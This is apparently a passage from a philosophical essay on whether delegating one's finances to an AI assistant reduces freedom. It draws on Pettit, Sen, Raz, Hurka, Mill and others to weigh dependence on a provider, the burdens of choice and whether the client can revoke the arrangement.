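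Pettit adds an argument about adaptation, citing Isaiah Berlin and Sen's *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985). If getting what one prefers were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer prison. By the same reasoning, an assistant that offered only one fund could make its clients free by persuading them to like it. A client is therefore free to choose between two funds only if they would get either one if they preferred it.

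This is good support for empowerment as a measure, because it scores a situation by what a person could bring about, so an assistant can't raise the score by shrinking the client's wishes to fit what is on offer. But the measure can also count differences that philosophers would ignore. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives the example of a person who is free to speak on some topic and could do so by sending a newspaper a letter or an email. These are one option if no difference between them matters to the person or conventionally counts as mattering. On Pettit's account, a client who can choose among 100 funds that all track the same shares has one option, whereas an empowerment measure that treats each fund as a separate outcome would give the client 6.6 bits.

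### What if the assistant could stop complying?

Pettit disagrees with a simple reading of Sen mainly about people who get what they want only because someone more powerful allows it. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides on a whim to pay for his poor subjects' food, teachers and medical treatment. The subjects live well and may even be free to refuse the help. But Pettit concludes that they lack freedom in these matters, because nothing binds the ruler to continue, however likely he is to do so.

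Pettit supports this with another version of the prison argument. If control that depends on a master's favour counted as freedom, people could make themselves free by flattering their masters. He finds that repellent even when the flattery works. His view belongs to the *republican* tradition, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not they use it.

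The financial client is in the subjects' position if the assistant could stop complying and the client has no way to act without it. Whether software can have goodwill doesn't matter here, because the company that runs the assistant can change its behaviour, raise the price or close the account. A client who can move their money elsewhere the same day has little to fear from this, but one who no longer has the passwords depends on the company's favour, even if the assistant has carried out every instruction so far.

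Sen accepts that Pettit has identified something real but denies that it is the whole of freedom. He compares three situations of a disabled person who can't leave her house alone:

- Nobody helps her, and she stays at home.
- Volunteers or a social security system always help her, so she goes out whenever she likes.
- She has well-paid servants who must obey her, and she goes out whenever she likes.

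The republican view classes her as unfree in the first situation because she can't go out, and in the second because she can go out only with help that could stop. Sen replies that being able to leave the house makes an enormous difference, and that a theory that ignored this would imply that public support can't add to a disabled person's freedom. He would keep both ideas of freedom. The same reply works for a client who was too ill or confused to manage money before the assistant arrived, because even an assistant that its maker could withdraw gives them a power they didn't have.

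Begon sets a stricter standard for what governments should aim for. Begon argues that help that might stop isn't enough, because people can't plan their lives around it and may have to try to stay in the helpers' favour. People also need some control over which options they will continue to have. Begon mentions that machines could replace the servants in Sen's example, which would avoid any ethical worry about employing servants. The example still works only if the machines, like the servants, have to obey.

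Empowerment doesn't measure this kind of dependence. Its formula takes the assistant's behaviour as given. Unless the designer's model includes the chance that the assistant stops obeying, an assistant that obeys but could stop tomorrow scores the same as one that is bound to obey. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 robot comes closer to what Pettit wants, because its obedience adds to people's power only once it has committed to obey.

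Companies, unlike that robot, can break their commitments. A client therefore also needs safeguards outside the assistant, such as a legal duty on the provider, a bank that will accept the client's own signature or a rival service that can take over. Pettit accepts that independence from others' favour comes in degrees, so each one would make the client somewhat freer, though not fully independent.

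### When having the option is the trouble

Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that choices also bring burdens, whereas the discussion so far has treated a choice as worth having or, at worst, useless. A person has to gather information and spend time deciding. Because they could have chosen otherwise, they become responsible for the result, even if they do nothing. Other people can also press them to choose in a particular way.

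A client who can sell their shares at any moment may feel obliged to follow the news, and after a crash their family can ask why they didn't sell. Having a choice of investments can therefore burden even someone who chooses well. An assistant could take over the research, but the client could still be blamed for the decision. This may be why some people pay to avoid even a choice that takes a few seconds.

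In *Against the Right to Die* (1992), J. David Velleman argues that an option can harm a person who never takes it. Someone invited to dinner can accept or decline, but can no longer be absent except by choice, and may owe the host an explanation for declining. Velleman argues that patients who gain a right to be helped to die may likewise have to justify staying alive, and that this can harm those who want to live.

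Suppose a cousin keeps asking the client for loans. As long as the client can transfer the money, each refusal is a personal decision that the cousin can resent. If only the assistant can make transfers and it accepts no new instructions, the client can truthfully say that there is nothing they can do. A control-maximising assistant would restore the client's ability to lend, and the cousin would start asking again.

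That protection works only because the client can't override it, which is the situation Pettit warns against. No arrangement can fully satisfy both arguments. A partial solution is to require notice, such as a month, before the client's changes to the instructions take effect. The cousin then can't get money out of the client in an evening, but the client can still take back control of the finances.

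Dworkin and Velleman can both accept that the client loses some freedom when they lose the option. Their arguments are about whether the client is better off with the option, which Sen would treat as a separate question. These arguments are a strong objection to an assistant that always adds options, but a much weaker one to an assistant that lets people give options up.

### Would it matter if somebody else ran one's life well?

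People can value freedom for its results or for itself. Sen contrasts the economists Milton Friedman, who defended freedom mainly because it is productive, and James Buchanan, who gave priority to liberties without justifying that priority by their results. If the client's freedom matters only for its results, and the assistant gets better results, the client loses nothing that matters by handing over the finances.

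Mikhail Valdman makes a similar argument about a person's life as a whole in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010). He holds that running one's own life has no intrinsic value, so a person who let a trustworthy agent run it well would lose nothing valuable in itself. On this view, most objections to the financial assistant are doubts about whether it is competent and trustworthy, and they would no longer apply if those doubts were resolved.

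That is a demanding condition. An assistant with a ten-year record of good returns may still misjudge how the client would feel about selling a parent's house. Pettit's worry also applies, because the client may have no way to check that an agent making all the decisions is still trustworthy. But Valdman can accept both points as reasons for caution without granting that self-government is valuable for its own sake.

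Joseph Raz takes the opposing view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describing an autonomous person as part author of their own life. On his view, a life can go well in every other respect and still be worse because someone else shaped it. Thomas Hurka argues in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987) that autonomy is valuable because of what a choice accomplishes. Someone who picks one option out of ten brings about that option and also prevents the other nine, so they achieve more than someone who had only one option, even if the result is the same.

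Hurka's argument is the most direct philosophical support for a control-maximising assistant, because it implies that additional options are valuable even when they don't change what a person ends up with. But it supports an assistant that gets people to use their options. A client who could overrule the assistant every month but never thinks about it isn't rejecting any alternatives, so most of the value Hurka describes is missing.

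A person can be the author of her life without making every decision in it. A surgeon who hands over her investments so that she can spend more time with her patients may shape her life more than one who spends every Sunday comparing funds. But finding the cheapest mortgage is a choice of means, while deciding how much to spend now and how much to leave to her children is a choice of ends. If she tells the assistant to "run my finances", she hands over both, unless she has written down how she wants to divide the money. On Raz's account, she has most reason to keep the choice of ends, even if the assistant could predict her answer.

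The surgeon could also object to an assistant that kept consulting her for her own good. Begon defines paternalism as interference with a person's autonomous choices, motivated by distrust of their ability to decide in their own best interests. The surgeon's instruction not to be consulted was an autonomous choice. Begon defends giving people control as a goal of public policy partly to avoid paternalism, and this doesn't justify an assistant in making the surgeon exercise control that she has deliberately set aside. Begon also holds that people can benefit from things they did nothing to bring about, so we can value control without thinking that a pension is worth less to its owner because somebody else managed it.

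In January 2026, Anthropic published a version of its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI models to behave. It treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. By that test, the surgeon can delegate her investments without the assistant trying to draw her back in, while someone who had said they wanted to learn about money should get a different kind of help. The test allows for people who value control without assuming that everyone should want as much of it as possible.

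### Handing over for good

John Stuart Mill opposed almost all interference with choices that affect only the chooser, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for people who sell themselves into slavery. He argued that society leaves people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty. A person who sells themselves gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, so respect for liberty can't be the reason for enforcing the sale.

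A client who hands their finances to an AI assistant but can dismiss it next week keeps their liberty. They exercise it when they hand over the finances and each time they leave the arrangement in place. If they sign a contract that forbids them ever to take the money back, Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery begins to apply, although a person without control of their money still has far more freedom than a slave.

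Mill recognised that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom. Someone who buys an annuity permanently gives up a lump sum for an income for life, and nobody considers them enslaved. The annuity ties up one sum on known terms, whereas an irrevocable instruction to run everything covers decisions that neither the client nor the assistant can foresee, which makes it much closer to Mill's case of voluntary slavery.

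If there is a 5% chance each year that the client permanently abandons one of their written priorities, such as paying off the mortgage early, the chance that the priority still reflects what they want is about 60% after ten years and 36% after twenty. An assistant that kept following the original page after such a change would be acting on a wish the client no longer has. If the client can revise the page, they can keep what Sen calls effective power for as long as the arrangement lasts.

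Sen might still accept an irrevocable arrangement if the assistant kept track of the client's changing wishes. But Pettit argues that a power able to stop people from opting out of a benefit could presumably also stop them from opting in, so they would have to stay in favour with whoever holds it. For example, an assistant that can refuse to return the client's savings can also refuse to pay their rent.

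In Pettit's account, an obstacle reduces a person's freedom of choice only if it is not subject to that person's own will. A spending limit that the client set and can remove therefore does not reduce the client's freedom, even if it blocks a purchase today. The same limit would reduce the client's freedom if only the assistant could remove it.

The positions give different answers when the assistant serves the client well, depending on whether the client can end the arrangement.

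| View | If the client can end the arrangement | If the client can never end it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom is direct control | Less free while they leave decisions to the assistant | Less free for good |
| Freedom is effective power (Sen) | As free, and perhaps freer | As free only while the assistant keeps up with their wishes |
| Freedom must not depend on favour (Pettit) | As free, if they can leave without anyone's permission | Less free, even if nothing ever goes wrong |
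| Authorship matters in itself (Raz, Hurka) | Some loss, depending on which decisions they gave up | A greater loss |
| Self-government has no intrinsic value (Valdman) | No loss of anything valuable in itself | No such loss, but no remedy if the agent goes wrong |
| Liberty can't justify its own surrender (Mill) | No objection | Liberty is no reason to enforce a total surrender |

The idea of freedom as direct control and Hurka's view both support an assistant that maximises the client's control. Sen's effective power, Valdman's argument and the drawbacks that Dworkin and Velleman describe count against it. Pettit's and Mill's views allow an assistant to take over the client's finances, as long as the client can take them back.

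To take back delegated decisions, a client needs more than a contractual right to do so. After ten years of not being consulted, they may not know which accounts they have, what their insurance covers or how to file a tax return. If they dismissed the assistant, they would have to hire another at once. They don't depend on any one company if several good assistants compete for the work. If there is only one, the right to dismiss it is of little use, because they depend on it much as an oil-rich ruler's subjects depend on him for food.
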